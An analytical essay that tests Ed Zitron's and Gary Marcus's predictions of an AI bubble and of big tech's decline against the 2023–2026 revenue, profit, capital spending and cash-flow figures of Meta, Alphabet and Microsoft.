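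Zitron's own view of Google should have made him more careful about forecasting its user numbers. He argued that Google was forcing AI into all its products because it had run out of ways to grow, and as Dennis Snell pointed out to Luu, a company willing to do that can raise its user numbers almost as far as it likes. Zitron did write, in the same February essay, that user numbers don't show whether a product makes money. That is a good point, and 750 million users don't refute it, but it doesn't rescue his forecast, which was about users.

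The Cursor forecast missed by an even wider margin. Cursor is a coding assistant that runs largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's. According to Luu's summary, which Tsai quotes, Zitron thought that Cursor was dying and would sell at a fire-sale price, and that even $10 billion wasn't plausible. Elsewhere, Luu says Zitron implied the $10 billion limit when he said that Cursor had no realistic buyer. Both versions were wrong, because SpaceX bought Cursor in 2026 for $60 billion, six times that limit.

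Zitron argued in August 2025 that AI startups were raising money at such high valuations that they could never sell or go public. That worry is reasonable when buyers are careful about price, but buyers overpay in a bubble, and Zitron was certain that AI was in one. He could have predicted that somebody would overpay for Cursor and then regret it. That forecast could still come true, because the sale doesn't show that Cursor is worth $60 billion.

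### "No later than Q2 2026"

Apparently in November 2025, someone asked Zitron to guess when the AI bubble would pop, and he answered, "No later than Q2 2026". Tsai quotes the exchange from Luu's list. The month is an inference from Pixel Envy, which notes that the incorrect predictions Luu documented run up to November 2025.

Neither of Zitron's conditions from 2024 had occurred by the end of the second quarter, on June 30, 2026. OpenAI had agreed to its largest funding round so far three months earlier, Anthropic was still independent, and no big cloud company had publicly retreated from AI. On April 21, ten weeks before the deadline, Zitron told his readers that things were "beginning to unwind". In August he was still describing ways OpenAI might fail.

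In his defense, the question invited a guess, and people answer such questions more loosely than they write essays. But "no later than June" sets an outer limit, which suggests that he expected the pop to come sooner. Someone who thought June was the most likely month would say "around June".

Zitron's mistake was smaller than Marcus's, at least so far. If historians decide that the bubble popped in November 2026, when Marcus said it seemed to have popped, Zitron's deadline will have been about five months too early and Marcus's 2024 deadline nearly two years too early. *Vanity Fair* later asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, and he said he had learned a lot in those two years, according to Pixel Envy.

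### Market falls and partial successes

The share prices of AI companies have fallen sharply several times since 2024, and each fall has led someone to say that the collapse had begun. Zitron was fairly restrained after the August 2024 fall, writing correctly that "we're not quite at the bubble popping yet".

In March 2025, Marcus said that the deflation "may" have started, pointing out that Nvidia's shares had fallen 17.75% since the start of the year and that Microsoft seemed to be pulling out of data center contracts. Nvidia's shares evidently recovered, because in November Zitron thought that the company made up 8% or more of the value of the US stock market. Marcus misread the market, but since he had only said "may", this doesn't count as a failed forecast.

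In the same March 2025 essay, Marcus also predicted that language models would end up "virtually free", that programmers would use them a lot, and that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) would disappoint. He was right about the programmers. He was partly right about the price, since The Argument reports that AI as capable as GPT-4 now costs about a thousandth of what it did when OpenAI released that model. But many customers moved on to better models and kept paying. His prediction about agents seems to have been wrong, since some of these customers pay $100 a month or more for them.

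Zitron also suggested that language models might "ultimately" be an industry of $30 billion or $40 billion a year. By April 2026, the monthly revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, multiplied by twelve, came to more than $50 billion combined. Zitron doesn't believe the figures. He told *Vanity Fair* that the industry was probably worth $30 billion a year once you removed the "insane financialization", but nobody can check that estimate until he says which revenue he would remove.

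In 2026, some market watchers stopped talking about a single AI bubble. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported an economist's view that a second, rarer kind of bubble was still growing. In August, *There isn't just one AI bubble, strategist says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described a "rolling sequence of bubbles". This may well be a more accurate picture, but it makes predictions harder to check, because a skeptic who never specified which bubble he meant can claim success when any of them bursts.

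The falls of November 2026 are the best evidence the skeptics have had from the stock market, and Zitron deserves some credit for predicting them. A year earlier, he had told Bateman that a crash would start with Nvidia. Its revenue had just grown 55% in a year, which disappointed investors used to more than 100%. He expected hedge funds to sell first and ordinary investors to panic after them. Nvidia's fall in November 2026, despite strong results, is the kind of reaction he described, though he didn't foresee the chief executive's exit, which probably explains part of the fall.

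The falls in Nvidia's and Oracle's shares don't meet either of the conditions for collapse that Zitron set in 2024. They come closer to Marcus's 2024 warning that a lot of people might "lose their shirts", since anyone who bought Oracle near its peak has lost a great deal. But Marcus also expected investors to stop investing at the old rate, and Anthropic has just raised more from them than any company ever has in an initial public offering.

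### Forecasts still open

The next deadline, December 31, 2026, is very close. Zitron titled his last paid edition of 2025 "How The AI Bubble Bursts In 2026". Zitron (2026) made a vaguer prediction in a podcast monologue, saying he had "a strong gut instinct" that 2026 would be the "year of reckonings" for the bubble. Both sides could probably find events that year that fit this description.

The February 2027 date rests on a calculation by Jon Sakoda, a venture capitalist, that venture capital firms would run out of money in six quarters if they kept investing at the rate of mid-2025. Without their investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, the money would last until 2028. The calculation may have been sound, but it counted only venture capital, and Anthropic has since found another source of money in the stock market. The industry could still collapse by February 2027, but probably not because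 venture capitalists have run out of money.

In the same article, Zitron listed the collapse of CoreWeave, which builds and rents out AI data centers, among the things that would have to happen. He wrote that CoreWeave had to finish a site in Denton, Texas, by October 2025, but he gave no date for the collapse.

His claim about Oracle has a longer deadline. Zitron wrote in *What If...We're In An AI Bubble?* that Oracle won't survive unless OpenAI can pay it $70 billion or more a year within four years. In August 2025 the figure under discussion was $30 billion a year by 2028. The fall in Oracle's share price suggests that investors share his worry. But Oracle is a big company with other customers, and it might survive without OpenAI's money by canceling data centers, selling assets or renegotiating its debts.

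Bateman asked Zitron what would change his mind. Zitron first said he didn't know, then suggested a cost of 0.0001 cent per query. At that price, a billion queries would cost $1,000, so a lab could become very profitable long before it met his test.

In the same interview, he said big tech would need $2 trillion of extra revenue from AI by 2030 to make its spending worthwhile. He didn't say whether this was a total or a yearly figure. A total spread over five years would average $400 billion a year, while $2 trillion a year would be more than twice the combined 2025 revenue of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

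## Were Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft dying? Revenue and operating profit

In a talk in November 2024, Zitron said of Meta that "it's a dying product, and it's kind of a dying company". He said that "none of these companies anymore really know how to grow", naming Google and then Microsoft. He expected the industry to push AI into everything "in the desperation to try to reignite growth in a dying ecosystem". Luu quotes all three remarks. The talk was probably his speech at Web Summit, a technology conference, which he recommended to his readers a few weeks later. It was called *Why Are All Tech Products Now Shit?*, a title he said he hadn't written.

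The talk makes three claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

1. The companies have run out of ways to grow.
2. Their products are dying.
3. They are pushing AI into everything because they are desperate.

A few months earlier, Zitron had made a longer and milder version of the case in *Tech's biggest businesses have stopped growing. AI can't solve that for them*. He argued that "hyper-growth" was over. For years the industry had kept finding enormous new markets, such as smartphones and cloud computing, but now it seemed to have run out of them. He still expected successful technology companies, but fewer giants.

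His main evidence was website traffic. Similarweb's estimates showed visits to google.com down 5.3% since 2021 and visits to Amazon down 11.6%. Zitron acknowledged that these figures left out phone apps, and that the companies might still have revenue coming in and might still be gaining users. But he saw "no good way to spin" the fall in traffic. (Two of the few sites he listed as growing, Instagram and LinkedIn, belong to Meta and Microsoft.)

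Traffic estimates are a strange way to measure the growth of companies that publish quarterly accounts. An advertising business can earn more from fewer visits, and a cloud business hardly depends on visits. If these companies had stopped growing, it should have been visible in their revenue.

### What the companies earned

The table gives each company's revenue and operating income in billions of dollars. Growth is the change from the same period a year earlier. The margin is operating income divided by revenue.

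| Company | Period | Revenue | Growth | Operating income | Growth | Margin |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta | 2023 | 135 | 16% | 47 | 62% | 35% |
| | 2024 | 165 | 22% | 69 | 48% | 42% |
| | 2025 | 201 | 22% | 83 | 20% | 41% |
| | First half of 2026 | 117 | 30% | 42 | 10% | 36% |
| | Third quarter of 2026 | 64.6 | 26% | 13.0 | −37% | 20% |
| Alphabet | 2023 | 307 | 9% | 84 | 13% | 27% |
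| | 2024 | 350 | 14% | 112 | 33% | 32% |
| | 2025 | 403 | 15% | 129 | 15% | 32% |
| | First half of 2026 | 230 | 23% | 80 | 30% | 35% |
| | Third quarter of 2026 | 127.6 | 25% | 40.6 | 30% | 32% |
| Microsoft | 2023 | 228 | 12% | 101 | 21% | 44% |
| | 2024 | 262 | 15% | 118 | 17% | 45% |
| | 2025 | 305 | 17% | 143 | 21% | 47% |
| | First half of 2026 | 173 | 18% | 79 | 19% | 46% |
| | Third quarter of 2026 | 92.3 | 19% | 45.9 | 21% | 50% |

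The revenue and operating income figures up to mid-2026 come from Luu. His figures for Meta match the company's own results for 2024, 2025 and the first half of 2026. The third-quarter figures come from Meta (2026), Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results and, for Alphabet, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

Microsoft's figures need converting to calendar years because its fiscal year begins on July 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. The quarter Microsoft labels "FY27 Q1" ran from July to September 2026, which is the third quarter of calendar 2026. Calendar 2025 combines the last two quarters of fiscal 2025 with the first two of fiscal 2026. Testing Zitron's November 2024 forecast against fiscal 2025 would include several months that had already passed when he made it.

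Revenue grew in every row, and by more than 10% in nearly all of them. Alphabet's growth rose from 9% in 2023 to 25% in the latest quarter, and Microsoft's rose from 12% to 19%. Meta's growth has slowed during 2026, from 33% in the first quarter to 28% and then 26%, but all three rates are higher than its growth in any of the previous three years.

Operating income was less uniform across the three companies. Because business is seasonal, it's best to compare the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. Alphabet's operating margin rose from about 33% to about 35%, and Microsoft's from about 45% to about 46%. Meta's fell from 42% to 36%, as its operating income rose from $38.0 billion to $41.6 billion while its revenue rose from $89.8 billion to $117.1 billion. Its operating income grew by about 13 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

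### Before and after the talk

"Dying" describes the present and implies a forecast. Results from before November 2024 show whether Zitron's description was accurate when he gave it, but only later results can show whether the decline he implied then happened. Luu's tables don't separate these periods. This doesn't change his conclusion, but it makes the results from 2023 and most of 2024 look like evidence of a failed prediction, when Zitron could already have looked them up.

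The description was wrong at the time. In the quarter that ended about six weeks before the talk, Meta had revenue of $40.6 billion and costs of $23.2 billion, a margin of 43%, according to the comparison in Meta (2025). Alphabet's revenue had grown at double-digit rates for five quarters in a row before Zitron spoke. That count is based on EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026), which reports 13 such quarters in a row by September 2026, so the first was the third quarter of 2023.

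The forecast implied by the claim that these companies didn't know how to grow has also done badly. In 2025, the first full year after the talk, the three companies' combined revenue rose 17%, from $777 billion to $909 billion, and their combined operating income rose 19%, from $299 billion to $355 billion.

The milder claim, that these companies' hyper-growth has ended, is fair. Growth of 17% a year is far below the rates they managed when they were young, and nobody can double a $400 billion business every couple of years. But nearly every large company, including the healthy ones, grows more slowly than a startup, so this gives no reason to expect desperation.

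Meta's latest quarter fits Luu's argument least well, and his tables stop just before it. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, Meta's revenue rose 59%, but its operating income fell by a quarter, from $17.4 billion to $13.0 billion. Those two profit figures alone might suggest that Zitron had been right.

### Why Meta's profit fell

Most of the fall comes from a lawsuit. In August 2026, Meta agreed to settle claims by US state attorneys general about social media and teenagers' mental health, and it recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Without that charge, operating income would have been about $22.9 billion, 11% higher than a year earlier and 32% higher than in the last quarter before the talk. The margin would have been 35% instead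 of 20%.

It's reasonable to leave out a one-off charge when asking whether customers are deserting a company, because advertisers didn't spend less on Meta's apps as a result of the settlement. But Meta also took $2.4 billion of legal charges in the second quarter. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that, hours before the third-quarter results, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica data privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal. If it loses, the penalty would exceed a normal quarter's operating income. A company that takes large legal charges every few months should probably count some of them as a cost of doing business.

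Even without the settlement, Meta's margin fell by about five percentage points in a year. The accounts for the first half of 2026 show where the money went:

| Cost, as a share of Meta's revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Research and development | 27.9% | 33.6% |
| Cost of revenue (mainly running the services) | 17.9% | 18.4% |
| General and administrative (including legal charges) | 5.5% | 7.0% |
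| Marketing and sales | 6.4% | 5.4% |
| Left over as operating income | 42.3% | 35.6% |

Research and development accounts for 5.7 points of the 6.7-point fall in Meta's margin. Spending on it rose 57%, from $25.1 billion to $39.4 billion, while revenue rose 30%. The margin shrank because Meta decided to spend much more, presumably a good deal of it on AI, and not because people stopped buying its ads.

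Managers may be unable to reverse falling sales, but a company whose sales are rising more slowly than its research costs can cut the research, at least until it has signed contracts it can't get out of. If the research never pays off, Meta's shareholders will have lost a fortune, but they would still own a very profitable advertising business, which isn't what most people mean by a dying company.

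Meta's operating income will probably be lower in 2026 than in 2025. The company expects fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion, which would bring the year's total to between $255 billion and $258 billion. It expects costs of $175 billion to $179 billion for the year, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), on the Chinese news site DoNews. Even with the highest revenue and lowest costs in those ranges, operating income would be $82.7 billion, just under the $83.3 billion of 2025. In July, Meta still expected operating income to exceed the 2025 figure, but it has since raised its cost forecast by $10 billion, almost exactly the size of the settlement.

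Meta will probably report that its operating income fell in 2026 while its revenue rose by more than a quarter. Anyone who later looks only at the profit figures will need to know about the settlement to interpret the fall.

### Easy and hard comparisons

Meta's 62% growth in operating income in 2023 is the most impressive number in the first table, but it is one of the least informative because much of it was recovery from a poor 2022. Luu's growth rates imply that Meta's operating income in 2022 was about $29 billion on revenue of about $116 billion, a margin of only 25%. The 20% growth in 2025 is better evidence of health because it followed a very good year and came after the talk.

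Alphabet's 30% growth in operating income in the third quarter of 2026 also overstates its improvement. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and Alphabet took a charge of about $3.5 billion that quarter. Without the fine, Alphabet would have made roughly $34.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 instead of $31.2 billion. Growth to the latest quarter would then have been about 17%, which is still good, and the margin would have fallen from 34% to 32% instead of rising from just under 31%. Anyone who adds back Meta's settlement in 2026 has to add back Alphabet's fine in 2025 too, even though the first adjustment raises big tech's profit growth and the second lowers it.

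Exchange rates had a smaller effect. Meta's revenue grew 30% in the first half of 2026, but would have grown 28% at the previous year's exchange rates.

Net income can be even more misleading. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's net income rose 264% while its operating income fell 37%. Net income rose because a one-time tax charge had nearly eliminated it in the same quarter of 2025.

None of these adjustments changes the direction of the revenue figures, but they are a reason for some caution about any single percentage, especially one picked to win an argument.

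### A bad product and a rich company

The best defense of Zitron is that a product can get worse while its owner earns more. He made this argument himself in *What We're Fighting For* in early 2025, months after the talk, when he complained that big tech had turned worsening products into a booming business. He listed the latest quarterly profits of Meta, Microsoft and Google, all above $20 billion, and wrote that Facebook had been broken for years and had "never made more money than it does today".

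A company can earn more while its product gets worse for users. Suppose an app has 100 users who each see 10 ads a day, and advertisers pay one cent per ad. The app earns $10 a day. If its owner doubles the number of ads and 10 annoyed users leave, the remaining 90 each see 20 ads a day, and the app earns $18.

Luu gives an example from 2013, when he worked at Google. A search engineer told him that each time the company tested making ads look a little more like ordinary search results, it made a lot more money. An earlier study had found that such ads confused people. The engineer expected Google to make the change over several years, in steps small enough that colleagues who objected would struggle to argue against any one of them, and Luu says this happened.

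The writer Cory Doctorow described a similar pattern in a talk to lawyers reported by the ABA Journal. He argued that Google first delighted its users and, once they were hooked, began abusing them to attract advertisers, yet "we're all still using Google."

Meta's own figures fit this story fairly well. In the second quarter of 2026, the number of ads it showed rose 14% from a year earlier and the average price per ad rose 12%. Together, these increases account for the growth in its advertising revenue (1.14 × 1.12 = 1.28). The number of people using its apps each day rose only 3%, so each person saw roughly 11% more ads. Users may have been spending longer on the apps, so they weren't necessarily seeing more ads per hour. Either way, most of Meta's growth came from earning more per person rather than from adding people, as Zitron had suggested in 2024.

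Microsoft grew in the third quarter of 2026 even though some of its products shrank, so someone who correctly predicted trouble for Windows PCs could still have been wrong about the company. Revenue from devices and from Windows licenses sold to PC makers fell 22%, and revenue from Xbox content and services fell 2%. The division that contains these products shrank by 3%, but it brings in only about a sixth of Microsoft's revenue, and the rest of the company grew 25%.

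The accounts can't disprove Zitron's complaint that the products have got worse, because revenue doesn't measure whether people like what they're using. Heavy use is ambiguous evidence too. Alphabet said in October 2026 that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but people may search more because the results are useful or because they have to repeat searches to find what they want.

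But this reply supports the claim about products in a way that undermines the claim about growth. If Google can raise its revenue by making search worse, then it knows how to grow, even if the method may be unpleasant and a regulator might want to stop it. It's hard to see how Zitron could believe both that these firms had a booming business in worse products and that they no longer knew how to grow. Calling the products "dying" might have been defensible if he had meant their quality, but calling the companies "dying" wasn't.

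### Decline may come later

Another reply is that Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. Luu says this wouldn't be in the spirit of what Zitron said, which seems right, since Zitron was explaining what the companies were already doing. The reply still deserves an answer, because a company can report healthy results just before it collapses. BlackBerry's annual sales kept rising for nearly four years after Apple released the iPhone in 2007, then collapsed. In 2008, a table much like the one above would have seemed to refute anyone who called BlackBerry a dying company.

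Zitron suggested on the Equity podcast that the decline might come about because the big firms had grown "fat and lazy" and relied on customers who found it easier to stay than to leave. He thought startups could beat that, and that "anything you see on the web that sucks right now is at threat", according to an article carried by mediastreet.ie.

The imaginary app shows why this might happen suddenly. Suppose the owner doubles the ads again, to 40, and half of the remaining 90 users leave. The app earns 45 × 40 cents = $18, the same as before. The accounts looked very good until growth suddenly stopped, and by then most of the users had left.

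The first sign of trouble at Meta would be users leaving, but their number has grown. An average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day in September 2026, about 100 million more than a year earlier. Advertisers don't seem to be losing interest either, since the price of Meta's ads rose 14% in the third quarter, faster than in the second. These figures don't rule out a collapse in 2029, but people who expect one need other evidence for it.

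BlackBerry's problem was a competitor's much better phone. For Google, the most obvious equivalent is the AI chatbot, which can answer many of the questions that people used to type into a search box. In 2024, some people used this to make a plausible case against big tech. That case is awkward for Zitron, because he thinks chatbots have no really important use, and if he's right, they aren't much of a threat to Google.

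Zitron called Meta dying in 2024, and he would deserve little credit for that even if its revenue later declined. If revenue peaked at about $255 billion in 2026 and then shrank by 10% every year, which would be a disaster, it would still be about $167 billion in 2030, slightly more than in 2024. Revenue would have grown for two years after his claim and stayed above its 2024 level until 2031.

### Were they desperate?

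Zitron's claim about desperation is the hardest to check, because it concerns what executives were thinking. Luu argues that companies growing this fast don't look desperate. That is decent evidence but not conclusive, since executives at successful companies can panic too. They might have seen growth in internet users slowing in 2023, decided that the good years were ending, and rushed into the nearest new technology, even while revenue kept rising.

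Meta's spending on the metaverse, a virtual world that people would enter through headsets, is one thing that fits Zitron's account. By his figures, Meta had spent $36 billion on it by 2022, and hardly anybody used it. Reality Labs, the division that makes the headsets, lost another $8.6 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $833 million. Gerut reports that Meta now plans to move some of this spending to AI. Meta kept funding a failed bet and then made a much bigger one, so it could well be frantic for something new.

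It could also be a company with enough advertising profit to afford a failed bet. In the first half of 2026, Meta's apps made $50.3 billion in operating income, nearly six times what Reality Labs lost. A desperate company usually bets money it can't spare. Executives may also have behaved the same way because they thought AI would make money, feared that a rival would use it to take their customers, or found that it improved their existing business. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in July 2026 that AI was "accelerating our core business today". He has an interest in saying so, but rising ad prices are consistent with his claim.

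The pattern across the three companies offers little support for Zitron's theory. If a lack of growth caused the rush into AI, the fastest-growing company should have felt the least pressure to spend. Meta grew fastest of the three in 2023, 2024 and 2025, yet it now expects to put more than half of its 2026 revenue into capital expenditure, much of it for AI. Three companies are far too few to prove anything, and Meta may also have had the most ambitious chief executive, which could explain its spending.

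Even if desperation started the rush, Zitron's further claim that AI couldn't restore growth looks wrong so far. Google's cloud business, which sells computing power to AI customers among others, more than doubled its revenue in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Google's older businesses, including search and YouTube, grew 11% over the same period, so Alphabet would have been growing even without the cloud business.

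## What the three companies' profits leave out

A skeptic can accept every revenue and operating income figure for Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft and still believe that AI will lose these companies a lot of money. Operating income excludes interest on debt and gains or losses on shares in other companies. It includes only a small part of what the companies have recently paid for chips. It also counts a dollar from an AI lab that depends on investors' money the same as a dollar from a profitable bank.

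If these omissions are large enough, a company could report record operating profits until shortly before it got into serious financial trouble. This is a much better argument than calling Meta a dying company, but it combines several claims, and some would show up in the accounts years before others.

### Gains and losses on shares

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating income rose 30% while its net income fell 24%. A year earlier, Alphabet had gained $10.73 billion on its shares in other companies. This time it lost $8.66 billion on them, according to Xinhua. The $19.4 billion swing, before tax, was about twice the increase in operating income.

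We can learn little from the loss about whether AI is profitable. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes the analyst Luke Lango, who blamed Alphabet's stake in SpaceX and called the loss "accounting noise". *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* (정, 2026), a Korean report, blamed the stakes in both SpaceX and Anthropic. The fall in those shares didn't reduce Alphabet's sales of advertising or computing power.

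The same reasoning applies to gains, and here the skeptics have a good point. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reports that Alphabet earned $9.11 per share in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter it earned $2.12, though its operating income had barely changed. Alphabet has about 12 billion shares, so its second-quarter net income was roughly $110 billion, while its operating income was $40.8 billion. Around $70 billion must have come from outside the business, presumably in large part from gains on shares it owned.

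Amazon and Nvidia had such gains too. A blog post, *Portents Of Doom* (2026), cites a calculation by Baolian Wang that Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia made a combined $69.2 billion outside their operations in the first quarter of 2026. These gains raised the earnings of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, by around 12%. The post describes a loop in which higher share prices raise reported earnings, which then raise share prices again. If OpenAI had to raise money at a lower valuation, the loop would run in reverse.

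Microsoft's stake in OpenAI can have the opposite effect. In 2025 Microsoft used the equity method, which meant recording its share of OpenAI's profits or losses instead of changes in the value of the stake. OpenAI's losses therefore reduced Microsoft's net income even while investors were bidding up OpenAI's price. The stake cost Microsoft $3.09 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and added $207 million a year later. (A gain like this doesn't require OpenAI to make a profit. Under the equity method, it can also arise when the lab sells new shares to other investors at a high price.)

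Microsoft reported net income growth of 32% with the stake and 18% without it. The second figure is closer to its 21% growth in operating income and better reflects how the business did. In the previous quarter, profit rose 31% and operating income 18%, and gains on both OpenAI and Anthropic helped widen the gap, according to Open Magazine's *Microsoft Profit Jumps 31% to $35.8 Billion as AI, Cloud Drive Growth* (2026).

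Big tech's net income in 2026 therefore partly reflects the price of other companies' shares. This doesn't weaken the argument based on operating income. If the labs' valuations fall, the loss will usually appear in net income in the same quarter. Anthropic's shares now have a public price, so changes in that price should be visible in Alphabet's next results, early in 2027.

### Paying for chips now and counting the cost later

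Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 but deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from its profit, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Over the year, its capital expenditure rose 114% and depreciation 49%.

The spending has grown very fast. Rijo's growth rates imply that Alphabet spent about $13 billion in the third quarter of 2024 and about $91 billion in all of 2025. Alphabet expects to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 and more than $300 billion in 2027. Microsoft's quarterly spending, including leased equipment, rose from $19 billion in mid-2024 to $45.2 billion. Meta's nearly doubled in a year, and it forecasts $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

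This is how the three companies compared in the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars:

| | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Operating income | 40.6 | 13.0 | 45.9 |
| Cash from operations | 42.3 | 32.8 | 58.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 51.4 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Capital expenditure as a share of revenue | 40% | 54% | 43% |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 | −2.1 | 18.6 |

Meta's capital expenditure comes from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Microsoft's free cash flow is the cash from operations in 杨 (2026), *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报*, minus the cash spending in 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). The cash spending of $39.4 billion is lower than the $45.2 billion total because it leaves out some leased equipment.

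Two of the three companies, Meta and Alphabet, spent more cash than they took in during the quarter. It was Meta's first such quarter since it went public in 2012, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026). It was Alphabet's second in a row. Alphabet's free cash flow over twelve months fell from about $73 billion to $19.7 billion.

A skeptic can also point out that Alphabet's depreciation hasn't yet caught up with its capital spending. If the company kept spending $51.4 billion a quarter, its quarterly depreciation would eventually approach that amount, because everything it buys except land wears out. That would add about $43 billion to its quarterly costs, more than its current operating income. The full increase would take decades because buildings last a long time, but most of the increase from chips would come within about six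 years. Alphabet would stay profitable only if the new equipment brought in a lot of new revenue.

The result also depends on how long the chips last. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that roughly three quarters of the $45.2 billion went on short-lived assets, according to 凤凰网. That is about $34 billion a quarter, or $136 billion a year. The table shows what Microsoft's yearly depreciation would be, in billions of dollars, if it bought $136 billion of chips at the start of every year and they lasted either six years or three.

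| Year | Depreciation, six-year chips | Depreciation, three-year chips | Yearly batches running, six-year chips | Yearly batches running, three-year chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 23 | 45 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 45 | 91 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 68 | 136 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 91 | 136 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 113 | 136 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 136 | 136 | 6 | 3 |

The gap is widest in the third year, when the shorter life costs Microsoft an extra $68 billion, or 37% of its operating income at the latest quarterly rate. By the sixth year the two depreciation charges are equal, but with three-year chips Microsoft has half as many running, so it gets half the computing power for the same yearly cost.

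A company that expected its chips to last six years but got only three would probably find out late. Say it bought $120 of chips and has deducted $20 a year for two years, which leaves $80 on its books. If it then decides the chips have only one year left, it has to deduct all $80 in that year. Its reported profits would look good for two years and then fall sharply in the third.

The best reply is that a chip's working life depends on demand as well as wear. Hood also said that customers wanted more computing power than Microsoft could supply. While that shortage lasts, companies can find customers even for old chips, and six years may be reasonable. But if AI spending slowed, companies would have more chips than they needed, and the oldest would become worthless first. A three-year life is therefore most likely in the slump that skeptics predict.

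Part of Alphabet's shortfall in free cash flow had nothing to do with data centers. About $17.4 billion of cash went into items such as inventory, tax payments and bills that customers hadn't yet paid, whereas a year earlier such items had added $3.8 billion. Without this outflow, Alphabet's free cash flow would have been positive, at about $8.4 billion. Some of the inventory is probably TPU systems, complete machines built with Google's own AI chips, which Google may soon sell for cash.

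Over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's cash from operations rose 13% to $127.1 billion, but it chose to put slightly more than that, $132.0 billion, into capital expenditure. Lango described the problem as "how do we pay for it" rather than "nobody wants it".

Free cash flow is the best measure for spotting overspending early. *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Microsoft expected in July to keep its free cash flow above zero for the fiscal year to June 2027. Depreciation spreads the cost of capital spending over several years, so if the companies have overspent in 2026, their operating income may not show the worst effects until 2028 or 2029.

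### How much of the profit comes from AI

A company can make a lot of money and spend a lot on AI without making money from AI. Meta is the clearest case, since advertising supplied $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter. AI helps Meta choose which posts and ads people see, and better choices probably raise the price of ads. But Meta doesn't sell that improvement separately, so nobody outside the company can tell how much revenue it adds. Much of this work also uses older kinds of machine learning, which the skeptics never said would fail, so Meta's profits are weak evidence about generative AI in either direction.

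Alphabet's accounts are more useful because the company reports Google Cloud's results separately. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.71 billion, and its operating income rose from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion. It brought in a quarter of Alphabet's revenue but about three fifths of the company's revenue growth.

Cloud's share of the growth in profit was even larger. Its operating income grew by $7.5 billion, while Alphabet's total grew by about $5.9 billion, excluding the European fine that lowered the previous year's figure. So the rest of Alphabet earned less than it had a year before.

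Google Cloud's 36% margin leaves out some of the cost of creating what it sells. Google Cloud and Google Services (search, YouTube and so on) together made $50.3 billion of operating income in the quarter, but Alphabet as a whole made $40.6 billion. The $9.7 billion difference comes from costs that Alphabet doesn't assign to either division, including shared research on its general AI models and the costs of Waymo, its driverless-car company.

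Charging the whole $9.7 billion to Google Cloud would cut its profit to $1.4 billion. That would greatly overstate the division's costs, because the $9.7 billion includes Waymo, which has nothing to do with cloud computing, and AI models that also run in search. The true profit from AI is somewhere between $1.4 billion and the division's reported profit. It's also hard to tell how much of the cloud revenue comes from AI, since the division also sells ordinary storage and office software.

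Microsoft gives less detail. Azure, its cloud computing platform, brought in $33.17 billion, up 48% from a year earlier, which accounts for about $11 billion of the company's $15 billion of growth. But Azure also runs a lot of non-AI software, and Microsoft doesn't publish Azure's profit separately. Microsoft also sells an AI assistant, Copilot, which had 30 million paid users by mid-2026, up from 20 million a quarter earlier, according to Herrera.

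Most of these companies' profit comes from older businesses, as skeptics say, but a large part of their growth comes from selling computing power for AI. It's less clear whether they sell enough of it. *Portents Of Doom* quotes a J.P. Morgan estimate that the industry needs $650 billion in revenue a year to justify $5 trillion of investment, and a Bain & Co. estimate of $2 trillion a year, which may be the source of Zitron's own $2 trillion figure. At their latest quarterly rate, Google Cloud and Azure together bring in about $256 billion a year, including revenue unrelated to AI. That is about 39% of the first estimate and 13% of the second.

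### Customers who pay with investors' money

Much of the cloud growth comes from AI labs, which is probably the skeptics' strongest point. OpenAI alone brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of the total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft have grown quickly. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that they came to $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, an average of about $6 billion a quarter. If they rose during that year, OpenAI paid less than $6 billion in the first quarter. Excluding OpenAI's payments from both years, Microsoft's latest revenue growth would be at most about 15%, rather than 19%. That is still healthy growth, but OpenAI accounts for at least 25% of the revenue Microsoft added.

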